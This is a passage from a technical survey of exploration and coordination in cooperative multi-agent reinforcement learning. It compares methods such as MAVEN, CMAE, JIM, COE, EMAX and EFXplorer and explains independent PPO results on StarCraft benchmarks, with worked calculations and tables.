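These choices form a tree with A branches at every fork and A^N leaves. If seven robots have six actions each, choosing a joint action means following one path and comparing 7 × 6 = 42 branches. But the whole tree has 55,987 forks and 335,922 branches, more than the number of joint actions. A neural network avoids storing them all, but it must score the early branches without having followed most of the paths beyond them. Before training, it may well choose uniformly at every fork, which gives each joint action the usual probability of 1/A^N.

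Choosing in turn lets the agents match their random choices. In the penalty game, an autoregressive policy can play (a, a) half the time and (c, c) the other half, for a payoff of 10 every time. If two independent agents each choose a and c with equal probability, half of their joint actions are mismatches, and with a penalty of 100 their average payoff is −45.

The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates actions in this way. It relies on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

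Adv(a₁, …, a_N) = Σ Adv_i(a_i, given a₁, …, a_(i−1))

If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the joint action also has a positive advantage. Kuba and colleagues had already used this identity to update agents' policies one at a time, with each update accounting for the previous ones. In theory, the team's expected reward then never falls and learning converges to an equilibrium, but almost all equilibria in the hidden-combination game earn nothing.

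In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) compared these ways of choosing across 220 combinations of task, algorithm, action type and factorisation method, with five runs each. In most of their tests, a single controller observed everything and set several actions at once. In one task, it moved four particles that pushed boulders. Each particle had nine possible actions, which made 6,561 joint actions.

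Choosing actions autoregressively performed best overall, but it had to compute them one after another. Additive values gave the best balance between performance and computation. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, treating each joint action as a separate option performed worse than the other approaches.

For the boulder task, a network with 256 units in its last hidden layer needs about 1.7 million output weights to score every joint action, compared with 9,216 to score each agent's actions separately. Even so, Flavin and Sen found that listing every joint action was often faster, because a graphics processor can score them all in one operation if they fit in its memory.

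In another test by Flavin and Sen, a controller chose two actions with five options each, and only one of the two had much effect on the reward at any step. After 100,000 steps, PPO scored 6.7 with a single value estimate and 82 to 89 with a separate contribution for each action. Separate contributions helped because random variation in one action no longer obscured the effect of the other. A smaller search can't explain the gain, since there were only 25 combinations. Factorisation can make learning from existing data much faster, but they left tasks with difficult exploration for future work.

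### Policies that generate actions

*Diffusion* and *flow* models turn random noise into samples from a complicated distribution, such as that of realistic images. Used as policies, they can give an agent several quite different ways to act, instead of small variations on one. In *Diffusing to Coordinate*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion policy for each agent and encourage exploration by rewarding a scaled version of the team's joint *entropy*, a measure of how varied the team's actions are.

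Diffusion builds each action over many small steps, which is slow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing Faster to Coordinate*, replaced it with a flow model that needs only one step. They tested the method, OMAF, on ten tasks in which agents moved particles to targets or controlled parts of a simulated robot. OMAF outperformed all the competing methods on every task, including the earlier diffusion method. Its returns were up to 3.4 times those of competing methods, and it learned up to 10.5 times as efficiently from experience. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

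During training, OMAF samples several joint actions from the current policies and uses the joint value function to give more weight to those with higher estimated values. Performance fell substantially when it sampled only one. Sampling avoids scanning every joint action, but the candidates still come from the team's current policies.

OMAF's joint policy is also still the product of the agents' separate policies, so the agents can't coordinate their random choices as an autoregressive team can. In the penalty game, if each agent chose between two options with equal probability, their choices would again mismatch half the time.

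Rewarding entropy doesn't change this. When agents choose independently, the joint entropy is the sum of their individual entropies. With a fixed list of actions, it is highest when every agent chooses uniformly at random, and each joint action then has probability 1/A^N. OMAF fills its memory with experience from random policies before learning begins. Starting from random experience works well when partial progress earns a reward, as it usually does in simulated walking, where moving a little faster scores more.

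### Waiting for the first reward

QMIX can exactly represent the reward in the lifting task without penalties. Once it has learned that reward, seven robots beside the object need only 42 comparisons to select the joint lift. But random exploration still takes an average of 279,936 trials to produce the first successful lift, and until then the learned values don't favor lifting.

Tao and colleagues' experiments show how a good selection method can still lack useful data. In their risk-reward game, only A of the A^N joint actions earn a positive reward, and there is a large penalty if a single agent deviates from one of them.

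| Agents and actions | Joint actions | Chance of a positive reward per random trial | Result of choosing in several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 actions | 125 | 1 in 25 | always found the best joint action |
| 5 agents, 5 actions | 3,125 | 1 in 625 | usually found it |
| 5 agents, 8 actions | 32,768 | 1 in 4,096 | positive rewards too rare to learn from reliably |

The method still did better than its competitors in the largest game, but Tao and colleagues describe the positive rewards there as "too sparse to obtain". The number of comparisons needed to choose an action had risen only from 15 to 40. Uniform random choice would hit the best joint action once in 32,768 trials on average, and the team would have to explore differently to improve those odds, however it ranked the estimates.

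## Exploring as a team

Under ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration, each agent decides separately when to explore. The smallest change that turns this into team exploration is to make that decision for all agents with one shared random draw. With probability ε, all the agents explore at once, each choosing its own action uniformly at random. Otherwise, they all take the actions that currently look best.

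### A shared coin

Suppose a team has N = 5 agents with A = 6 actions each, ε = 0.1, and the reward improves only if all five switch to particular other actions at the same step. If each agent decides separately whether to explore, the chance of this switch is (ε/A)^N = (1/60)^5, or about 1 in 778 million per step. If one shared coin flip decides for the whole team, the chance is ε/A^N = 0.1/7,776, or 1 in 77,760 per step. The shared flip makes the switch 10,000 times likelier because the factor of 0.1 appears once instead of five times.

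The drawback is that the team rarely makes small departures from its current joint action. When the coin comes up "explore", all five agents choose actions at random, so every joint action other than the current one has the same low probability.

| Agents that must switch (k) | Average wait, separate decisions (steps) | Average wait, shared coin (steps) | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 77,760 | 915 times slower |
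| 2 | 4,674 | 77,760 | 17 times slower |
| 3 | 257,000 | 77,760 | 3 times faster |
| 4 | 14.1 million | 77,760 | 182 times faster |
| 5 | 778 million | 77,760 | 10,000 times faster |

A team that doesn't know k in advance could alternate between the two kinds of exploration from episode to episode. The wait would then be roughly twice the shorter of the two waits in each row, or about 170 steps for k = 1 and 156,000 for k = 5.

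A shared coin also interrupts learned behaviour less often. The five agents follow their current joint policy on 90% of steps, compared with 65% when they decide separately. They follow it for ten steps in a row 35% of the time instead of 1.3%, so they more often reach the situations where a new behaviour has to begin. Agents that use the same random seed can share the coin without exchanging messages.

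But the expected number of steps still grows in proportion to A^N. Even with ε = 1, five agents with six actions each need 7,776 steps on average to hit one particular joint action, and twenty agents need 3.7 × 10^15. To do better, the agents have to share some information about what to try, as well as when to try it.

### One draw for a whole episode

In *committed exploration*, a team follows one exploratory joint behaviour for many steps instead of drawing new random actions at each step. MAVEN, which Mahajan and colleagues proposed to remedy the failures of QMIX, does this with a shared variable z. A small network draws z at the start of each episode, and every agent uses it as an extra input when computing its action values. Each value of z therefore gives the team a different joint behaviour, which lasts until the episode ends.

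Two robots that choose actions independently both move right five times in a row about once in 60 million attempts. If z has 16 equally likely values and one of them makes both robots move right, the team completes the sequence in one episode out of 16. But one of those values must first become linked to this behaviour, and there are vastly more than 16 possible joint behaviours.

Without some pressure to differ, all the values of z could end up producing the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore rewards *mutual information* between z and the episode, which measures how much the episode reveals about z:

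I = H(z) − H(z | episode)

H is entropy, or uncertainty. The second term is too hard to compute, so another network, q, learns to guess z from what the agents did. Its guesses give a lower limit on the mutual information:

I ≥ H(z) + average of log q(z | episode)

With 16 equally likely values, H(z) is 4 bits. If all the values lead to the same behaviour, q's best prediction gives each a probability of 1/16, and the right-hand side is 4 − 4 = 0. If each value leads to recognisably different behaviour, q can give the correct value a probability of 1, and the right-hand side is 4. Training raises the right-hand side while also fitting the action values, and the network that draws z learns to favour values that bring high rewards.

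For a fixed z, MAVEN has the same kind of value function as QMIX, with the same limits on what it can represent. Its advantage is that the team can choose among several such functions.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a ten-step game for two agents. The first joint action sends the team in one of two directions, and a step with zero reward ends the game. The rewards in the two directions differ only at the far end, and the team can earn a total of 10 in one direction and 13 in the other. Over 20 random starts of 100,000 training steps each, QMIX got stuck at a median of 10, while MAVEN reached 13.

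In StarCraft II, MAVEN won substantially more often than QMIX on two of the benchmark's "super hard" maps, and about as often on easier ones. On one of the two hard maps, six units fight 24 enemies in a corridor, and on the other, six fight eight. Mahajan and colleagues also built a map on which two marines could reach an enemy by a short or a long route, then blocked the short route after five million steps. MAVEN soon switched to the long route, but QMIX never recovered.

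They then removed parts of the method on a smaller corridor map. Drawing z uniformly, instead of learning which values work, lowered performance. Performance fell further when they also removed the mutual-information reward. So both the variety of behaviours and the learned choice among them mattered on this map.

Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. Zhao, Pan and colleagues, in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested MAVEN on six tasks with rare rewards, and it did worse than plain QMIX on every one. In a foraging task with three agents, for example, MAVEN scored 0.16 and QMIX scored 0.49. Schäfer and colleagues found that MAVEN earned no reward in several foraging tasks. One likely reason is that the mutual information objective rewards behaviours for being different, whether or not they are useful. Until a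 behaviour earns some reward from the task, the network that draws z gets no training signal to favour it.

### Shared goals

The agents can share a goal, such as moving the box to a place where it has rarely been, instead of a variable with no fixed meaning. Liu and colleagues take this approach in CMAE (cooperative multi-agent exploration). The reward in the push-box game depends only on where the box is, so the agents can spread their visits over the box's 225 possible positions instead of the game's 11.4 million states.

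CMAE doesn't get told which variables matter, so it has to look for them. The state of the push-box game consists of six coordinates, two each for the agents and the box. The algorithm keeps a separate count of how often each value of each coordinate has occurred, and later adds counts for pairs and triples of coordinates. To find a set of variables that the team has explored poorly, it computes a normalised entropy

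η = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log M

where p(x) is the share of visits to value x and M is the number of possible values. If the agents have wandered over the whole grid, η for an agent's column is close to 1. If the box has almost always been in the same column, η for the box's column is close to 0. The algorithm picks a set of variables with probability proportional to e^(−η), so the box's column is about 2.7 times as likely as the agent's.

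It then takes a batch of past states from memory and picks as the goal the one with the rarest value of the chosen variables. All the agents train to reach it, using exploration policies separate from the policies that solve the task. Early in training the exploration policies choose many of the actions, and their share falls steadily to zero.

Liu and colleagues limited each set to at most three variables, so six coordinates give 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 sets. A seven-robot version of the game would have 16 coordinates and about 6.6 × 10^18 states, but only 696 sets. The search for useful variables therefore stays manageable as the team grows, if three variables are enough.

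On the three tasks where Q-learning had scored zero (Push-Box and two with doors and switches), CMAE succeeded in every test episode. Q-learning still scored zero when Liu and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar states, and so did two methods that reward agents for influencing each other. The results were less clear in StarCraft battles where the only reward came from winning or losing:

| Win rate with rare rewards | CMAE | QMIX | QMIX with a novelty bonus |
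|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 marines | 47.7% | 0% | 11.7% |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 44.3% | 0% | 19.8% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over five runs, and the results varied widely. The standard deviation for CMAE in the first battle was 35 percentage points. CMAE's win rate there fell to 25.4% without separate exploration policies and to 9.4% when the agents chose goals from the full state, so most of the gain came from choosing goals from a few variables at a time.

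This approach stops working in the third battle. The stalkers can win only by scattering the zealots across the map and fighting them one by one, which involves the positions of many units over a long period and can't be described by any set of three variables. The same battle was winnable with detailed rewards for damage and kills, though CMAE's win rate of 81% was lower than weighted QMIX's 92%.

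Goals also have to come from states the team has already visited. In the lifting task, CMAE could not use "the object is in the air" as a goal until the team had lifted it once. A set of three coordinates can't describe two robots standing beside the object, let alone seven robots.

### Novelty for the team as a whole

A *novelty bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It needs no goal and works well for single agents. In a team, giving each agent a bonus for observations that are new to that agent has two drawbacks. If ten robots are searching a building, each gets a bonus for entering rooms the others have already searched, so they duplicate work. And a robot's bonus runs out once it has seen everything individually, even if the team has tried few combinations of the robots' individual situations.

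Suppose two agents move along a line with 40 positions. If they walk side by side from one end to the other, each agent has no new positions left to visit, even though the pair has been in only 40 of its 1,600 joint positions.

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore base the bonus on the *joint observation*, which lists what all the agents observe. Their method, JIM, adds the same bonus to every agent's reward:

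bonus = max[ R(o′) − αR(o), 0 ] × √(2b(o′))

Here o and o′ are the joint observations before and after a step. R measures how unfamiliar an observation is over all of training. One network with fixed random weights turns the observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts badly for observations unlike those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. The first factor in the bonus is therefore positive when the team moves to a less familiar observation.

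The second factor, b, measures how different o′ is from everything earlier in the same episode. In the simplest case, with only a few possible observations, b is 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of times o′ has already occurred in the episode and λ is a small constant. This factor stops the team from collecting bonuses by going back and forth between the same observations.

Toquebiau and colleagues used the line of 40 positions as a test. A narrow peak in one corner of the joint space gives a reward of up to 12, and a wide hill in the opposite corner gives at most 0, so agents that follow the average reward move towards the hill. In the hardest version, QMIX found no positive reward in any of 15 runs. Individual bonuses helped somewhat, and the joint bonus helped most. With four agents, and therefore 2.56 million joint positions, QMIX alone found the best outcome in 2 of 11 runs, QMIX with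 individual bonuses in none, and QMIX with the joint bonus in 8.

Two simulated robot tasks with two agents help explain when the joint bonus matters. In the first, the agents had to push an object to a landmark, and plain QMIX failed because it almost never received the reward. Individual and joint bonuses worked equally well, since one robot could push the object alone. In the second task, the pair earned 10 per step if both stood on red landmarks, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. A single agent on blue or yellow earned the team 0.5. With the joint bonus, more than half of the 11 runs ended on red. With individual bonuses, only two did, and several ended with one agent on a landmark, which was worse than what QMIX usually learned without a bonus.

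Rewarding joint novelty scales poorly, because the number of joint observations, like the number of joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of agents. A large team could keep finding new combinations for longer than any practical training run, and most of them would be useless. JIM also gives no bonus for a new joint action that leaves the joint observation unchanged. If seven robots standing beside the object try to lift it and fail, they get no bonus for the attempt.

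### Counting what earlier agents chose

The method of Zhao and colleagues, called COE (conditionally optimistic exploration), counts joint actions directly. During training the agents choose one after another in a fixed order, although they still act simultaneously. Agent i picks the action a_i with the highest value of

Q_i(a_i) + c √[ 2 ln n(s, a₁, …, a_(i−1)) / n(s, a₁, …, a_i) ]

where n is the number of times the team has been in state s and chosen the listed actions. The second term is large for an action that agent i has rarely combined with its teammates' present choices. After training, the agents drop this term and act independently.

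Suppose two robots beside an object can each lift or stay. In 100 attempts, the second robot has lifted 50 times, so by its own count it has explored both actions equally. But the first robot lifted in only 10 of those attempts, and the second joined in just once. When the first robot chooses "lift" again, the second can calculate its exploration bonus from those 10 attempts alone, which gives √(2 ln 10/1) = 2.15 for "lift" and √(2 ln 10/9) = 0.72 for "stay". Its exploration now favours lifting together, which the pair has tried only once.

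Zhao and colleagues isolated this effect in a game with eight agents and three actions each. One of the 6,561 joint actions gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. All the others gave the same reward with a lower probability, which was 0, 0.4 or 0.8 depending on the version of the game. Agents that used conditional counts soon settled on the best joint action in every version, even when they estimated the rewards of their own actions separately. Agents that counted only their own actions found it slowly and unreliably.

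Conditional counts made the search orderly, but the game was also small enough to search. The runs lasted 20,000 steps, or about three for every joint action. Sixteen agents with three actions each would have 43 million joint actions.

The larger tests covered nine tasks, with five runs per method. All the methods shared the same QMIX base. COE had the highest average return on all six tasks with rare rewards:

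| Task with rare rewards | COE | EMC | QMIX | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Spreading out over landmarks | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 grid, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

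EMC is an earlier method that gives a bonus when a network fails to predict the agents' action values. In the three other tasks, COE did about as well as the alternatives. In the StarCraft battle between three stalkers and five zealots, now with detailed rewards, COE won 45% of the time, against 29% for MAVEN and 13% for QMIX. Its lead over MAVEN was not statistically significant.

Replacing conditional counts with separate ones lowered the return only slightly in the easiest foraging task, from 0.71 to 0.67, but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.23 with four agents and three items on the larger grid. This fits the idea that conditional counts matter more when coordination is harder to find by chance, though the pattern was less regular in other tasks.

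Zhao and colleagues warn that the counts can take up a lot of memory. In a large team, they would also contain little information for the agents that choose last. Suppose seven robots with six actions each have visited a state 10,000 times and spread their choices evenly. The fifth robot has about eight past visits in which the first four made the same choices as now. The seventh usually has no past visits that match the choices of the first six, so the counts can't guide its choice.

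### Disagreement as a sign that teammates matter

COE treats all untried combinations alike, although many of them involve nothing but robots walking around. In EMAX, Schäfer and colleagues direct exploration towards actions whose results depend on teammates. Each agent has five value networks with different starting weights, trained on different samples of the team's experience. It explores by choosing the action with the highest value of

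mean of the five estimates + β × standard deviation of the five estimates

Walking across an empty floor gives the same reward whatever the others do, so the five networks' estimates soon converge. Lifting a heavy object succeeds or fails depending on the partner, so the estimates continue to differ. If they are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With β = 1, the score is 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent chooses lifting over a move for which all five estimates are 0.3.

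Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to three standard algorithms and tested them on 21 tasks: eight in foraging, four in pushing a boulder, six in a warehouse and three with moving particles.

| Base algorithm | Average gain in final return | Tasks with a higher return (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-learning | 60% | 18 |
| VDN | 47% | 16 |
| QMIX | 539% | 20 |

The figure for QMIX is so large partly because plain QMIX earned no reward in several tasks. In the warehouse, QMIX failed to learn with or without EMAX, while EMAX more than tripled the returns of the other two algorithms.

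The most relevant result for teamwork comes from the four-agent boulder task, in which all agents must push in the same direction at the same step. VDN and QMIX learned to solve it with EMAX, while no algorithm without EMAX ever earned a positive return.

EMAX's overall gains don't measure exploration alone, because it makes two other changes. It trains each network towards the average estimate of all five, which makes learning more stable, and after training each agent acts on a majority vote of its networks. A foraging test gives more direct evidence about exploration. When an item needed several agents, those using the EMAX rule tried to pick it up more often than agents with the same trained networks that took the highest-valued action. Using five networks nearly doubled training time, and using eight gave no further benefit.

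Disagreement is an imperfect sign because random rewards can also make estimates differ, so an agent might be drawn to an action whose random rewards have nothing to do with its teammates. Disagreement can also disappear where coordination is needed, which matters more when rewards are rare. If the team has never managed a lift and failure brings no penalty, every attempt has returned 0. The five networks' estimates then converge to 0, and disagreement no longer draws the agents to lifting. The boulder task avoids this because a push by some but not all of the agents brings a small penalty. The result of pushing therefore varies with the teammates' actions even before the first success, which may partly explain why EMAX worked so well there.

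### Credit for each agent's contribution

A bonus for the whole team creates a problem of its own. If one robot enters a new room while another stands still, JIM pays both the same, so the idle robot learns that standing still is worthwhile. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, from February 2026, addresses this by asking how the team's joint observation would have differed if one agent had done nothing. The raw score of agent i is

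log p(o_i | others) − log p(õ_i | others)

where o_i is the agent's new observation, õ_i is its previous one, and "others" stands for what its teammates now observe. The method, CCL, estimates each probability by compressing observations into four numbers per agent and counting similar ones earlier in the episode. With n neighbours, it uses ψ(n + 1) in place of the logarithm, where ψ (the digamma function) is close to a logarithm for large n.

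The researchers describe the score as rewarding observations that fit well with what the team is doing. But their algorithm reverses its sign before using it:

bonus = min[ ln(1 + e^(−score)), 5 ]

Suppose the new observation has 2 neighbours and the old one has 10. The score is 0.92 − 2.35 = −1.43, and the bonus is 1.64. Moving the other way, from the rare observation to the common one, would give a bonus of only 0.21. As written, the algorithm mainly rewards agents for moving to less familiar observations. The neighbour counts use only agent i's own past observations, and teammates affect them only by setting how close an observation must be to qualify as a neighbour. The experiments test this rule, whatever the right interpretation of the score.

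In the main experiments, simulated rovers had to gather at distant sites, and the team received its reward only at the end of an episode. In the hardest version, teams of three to six rovers all had to observe a single site together. Rovers with an individual novelty bonus failed, while those with CCL learned to do it. The two-site versions used teams of six, eight and ten, and required three, four or five rovers at each site. Individual bonuses achieved moderate results there, and CCL did better. CCL also did better in three games where three agents faced an opponent.

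Adding the individual bonus to CCL sped up learning in the easier tasks but helped less with a single site. The researchers reported their results only as learning curves and compared CCL only with the individual bonus and this mixture. In the rover tasks, they multiplied an agent's bonus by a site's value when the agent came within range, so part of the guidance came from knowledge of the task. They expect CCL to weaken in larger teams, where estimates based on neighbours become less accurate.

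### Limits that protect existing teamwork

Any bonus changes what the agents are trying to maximise. Suppose a team can reliably earn a reward of 1 per episode by doing its task, or collect a novelty bonus of 0.02 on each of 100 steps by wandering off. Wandering earns a total reward of 2, so the agents give up the task. A smaller bonus avoids this but may be too weak to help when exploration is needed.

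Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, replace the sum of reward and bonus with a constraint. Their method, EFXplorer, seeks as much novelty as possible subject to the condition that the team's task reward doesn't fall below that of its current policy. At each step, agent i's training signal depends on

min( task advantage, expected future novelty − z_i )

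The task advantage is how much better the joint action is for the task than the team's usual behaviour. The *budget* z_i is the amount of novelty that the agent should reach. Suppose a joint action has a task advantage of −0.5 and a novelty surplus of 2. Adding the two would give 1.5 and encourage the action. EFXplorer takes the minimum instead, which is −0.5, so it discourages the action however novel it is.

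After each batch of training episodes, the algorithm picks the most novel episode among those whose task reward exceeded a running average, and moves the budgets part of the way towards that episode's novelty level. The team therefore explores more only when exploration has coincided with good task performance.

Son and colleagues' method, EFXplorer, measures novelty by how hard an agent's current state is to reach from any earlier state in the episode, using distances that a network learns from experience. They tested it on teams of two to ten agents, with five runs per task. In one task, eight agents start at opposite ends of a corridor and must swap sides, but at most two can pass at once. If they all head straight for the goal, they collide and jam the corridor, so some have to move aside first. EFXplorer did better than standard methods and other exploration methods on the main tasks,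 though Son and colleagues report this mostly as learning curves.

Ordinary bonuses are sensitive to their weight. In the corridor, a weight of 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 both gave worse results. Fixed budgets also failed, because a low one suppressed exploration and a high one disrupted the team's coordination. EFXplorer adapts its budgets, but it has its own setting for how fast they adapt, and the best value ranged from 0.1 for balancing a load to 0.7 for the corridor. Training took about 1.7 times as long as with the standard method EFXplorer builds on.

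Individual novelty worked better than joint novelty here, the opposite of what Toquebiau and colleagues found. Several differences could explain this. Most of the teams were larger, which makes joint novelty harder to estimate, and most of the tasks gave frequent rewards for progress. The constraint also reduces the damage that individual exploration does.

Frequent rewards also matter for EFXplorer because, if every episode's reward is 0, none can exceed the running average and the budgets never grow. The method also can't make a simultaneous switch more likely by itself. If a team in the climbing game is getting a reward of 7 and one agent switches alone to the best action, the reward drops to −30, and the constraint discourages that switch. The constraint would allow (a, a), which gives 11, but the agents still have to choose it together by chance.

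### Team size and central information

The tests of CMAE and JIM used two to four agents, and those of CCL and EFXplorer used up to ten, far fewer than the 80 marines of Farquhar and colleagues. The difficulties the researchers report, such as long lists of counts and unreliable estimates of joint novelty, all get worse as N grows. It is also unclear which method is best, because the main comparisons for JIM, COE, EMAX, CCL and EFXplorer don't include any of the other four.

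Most of the methods need information during training that no single agent has. CMAE and COE count full states, JIM combines all the agents' observations, and COE also gives each agent its predecessors' choices. This information is easy to get in a simulator, but physical robots that learn while working would have to send it to each other or to a central computer at every step. After training, the agents can act separately, although MAVEN's agents must still receive the same z at the start of each episode.

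How much these methods help a team depends on whether there is any progress to detect before the reward. When seven robots are scattered over a grid, a shared goal or a novelty bonus can bring them all to the object together much more often, because their positions change gradually and the algorithm can record progress. Once they are there, lifting the object requires an unknown combination of actions, with no partial success. Keeping a perfect count of the joint actions tried would then only halve the average search, by letting the robots avoid repeats.

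## When separate random exploration is enough

Teams whose agents explore separately often do well in tasks with enormous numbers of joint actions. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of small battles, includes one in which 27 marines fight 30. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) puts the number of joint actions in this battle at about 10^42. A team that trains for ten million steps can try at most one in 10^35 of them, yet independent learners have won about 70% of their games there. A large number of joint actions therefore doesn't by itself make a task hard to explore.

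### Independent learners in StarCraft

These learners use the policy-gradient method PPO. Each agent explores by sampling actions from its own probability distribution. In *independent PPO* (IPPO), an agent estimates future reward from its own observations. In *multi-agent PPO* (MAPPO), that estimate can use information about the whole battle during training, but the agents still sample their actions separately.

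PPO limits how far one update can move a policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and Adv is its advantage, the update maximises the average of

min( ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Adv )

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action has probability 0.5, the update has no reason to push it beyond 0.6. Teammates then change gradually, which gives each agent a more stable environment to learn in. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tested when they removed the clipping. Lowering the learning rate instead did not make up for it.

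Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison on 23 SMAC maps in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. The table gives median win rates for some of these maps. The joint action counts assume that each unit has one attack action per enemy and six other actions.

| Battle | Joint actions | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
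|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 729 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 7.5 million | 60% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings in a corridor | 729 million | 80% | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 27 marines against 30 | about 10^42 | – | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |

IPPO won more than 80% of games on every map except the largest. MAPPO did much better there, but its agents also explore separately, so its advantage must come from better value estimates. Results also depend on implementation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a 0% win rate for an early version of MAPPO on the corridor map, where Yu and colleagues later reached 100%.

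*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Atif and Atif cite the benchmark as evidence that independent learners with neural networks are often competitive. The benchmark gave PPO and similar methods ten times as many steps as methods that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, so it doesn't show that the two groups learn equally well from the same amount of data.

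### What SMACv2 changed

Winning at SMAC required less than researchers had assumed. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity, so the agents could only learn a schedule of actions. On several maps they won as often as agents with normal observations, and with MAPPO they still had a high win rate in the battle of 27 marines against 30. Some version of this approach learned a good policy on all but four maps.

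These results cast doubt on SMAC as a test of whether agents respond to each other. But they don't weaken the evidence about exploration, because the teams still had to find a winning sequence of joint actions through separate random choices.

SMACv2 randomises the types of units and their starting positions in every episode, so a memorised schedule no longer works. Another version hides some enemies from all but the first agent to spot them. Ellis and colleagues found that leading algorithms struggled with many of the new scenarios. The algorithms could have struggled because the line-ups were unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show that exploration had become the obstacle.

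*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argued that success on modern benchmarks can rest on fragile agreements between agents that trained together, but the same models learned to base their behaviour on observations when the task required it. Good scores from independent learners are therefore evidence about particular tasks.

### Why these battles are easier than they look

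Frequent rewards make a large difference. SMAC normally rewards damage and kills as well as victory, and with those rewards QMIX won 96.9% of battles between two teams of three marines. When Liu, Jain and colleagues rewarded only the final result, QMIX won 0% of the same battles, which have 729 joint actions. QMIX did better than that with 10^42 joint actions and frequent rewards. The two studies used different training settings, but the gap is too large to fit a simple rule that more joint actions make exploration harder.

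The coordination order is also often one in these battles. Suppose three marines each remove one point of health per step, and two enemies have six points each. If two marines shoot the first enemy and one shoots the second, the first enemy dies after three steps, and all three marines then finish the second in one more. The first enemy can shoot back for three steps and the second for four, a total of seven. If the third marine also attacks the first enemy from the start, the enemies die after two and four steps, which reduces the total to six. One marine can therefore improve the result by changing its own behaviour, even if the others don't change theirs.

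Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly suggest that agents can break a difficult joint choice into a series of easier ones because a battle lasts many steps. They also found that IPPO was prone to relative overgeneralisation in Stag Hunt, a hunting game with a penalty of 2. IPPO has no general protection against misleading averages, so its success in SMAC must depend partly on the battles themselves.

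Independent learning looks less effective in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see their teammates' cards but not their own, and must give hints. In tests by Yu and colleagues, IPPO's average score fell from 24.0 with two players to 20.8 with five, while MAPPO's fell only from 23.9 to 23.0. This may be because a new way of hinting helps only if both the giver and the receiver adopt it. But adding players also adds hidden information to account for, so the scores don't measure the effect of exploration alone.

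Many tasks also have a large number of good joint actions. In STAT, the task-allocation simulation by Cardei and colleagues, suppose nine free agents choose uniformly at random among 25 tasks. The chance that they all choose different ones is

(24/25) × (23/25) × … × (17/25) = 19%

Clashes waste little time, since random choice makes an average of only 1.3 of the nine agents wait for a step. Travel distances make some assignments better than others, but nearly all produce useful work.

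The agents in these StarCraft experiments also shared network parameters. If shooting a wounded enemy works well for one marine, the update changes every marine's policy. If such updates raise each of seven agents' probability of taking a useful action from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all seven take it at once rises from 0.8% to 48%. Sharing parameters doesn't link the agents' random draws, but Yu and colleagues found that it made learning more efficient.

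### When the reward is a sum

Separate learning works especially well if each agent makes its own contribution to the reward:

R = r_1(a_1) + r_2(a_2) + … + r_N(a_N)

When agent i chooses action a, the average team reward is r_i(a) plus the average contribution of its teammates. If the agents choose independently, the teammates' average contribution is the same for all of agent i's actions, so the agent ranks its actions correctly however its teammates behave. The best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, so no agent has to search the A^N combinations.

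Teammates do add noise. Let σ² be the variance of one teammate's contribution and Δ the gap between an agent's best action and its next best. If the agents explore uniformly, each action gets about 1/A of the trials, and the number of steps needed to separate the two averages is roughly

2A(N − 1)σ²z²/Δ²

where z sets the desired confidence. Suppose each agent has six actions, one of which is correct, and the team earns 1 for each agent that chooses correctly. Then σ² = (1/6)(5/6) = 5/36 and Δ = 1. To have about a 95% chance that every agent ranks its correct action first, z must be about 3.0 for seven agents and 3.7 for eighty.

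| Agents | Joint actions | Steps needed when agents learn separately from the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 279,936 | about 90 |
| 80 | 1.8 × 10^62 | about 1,800 |

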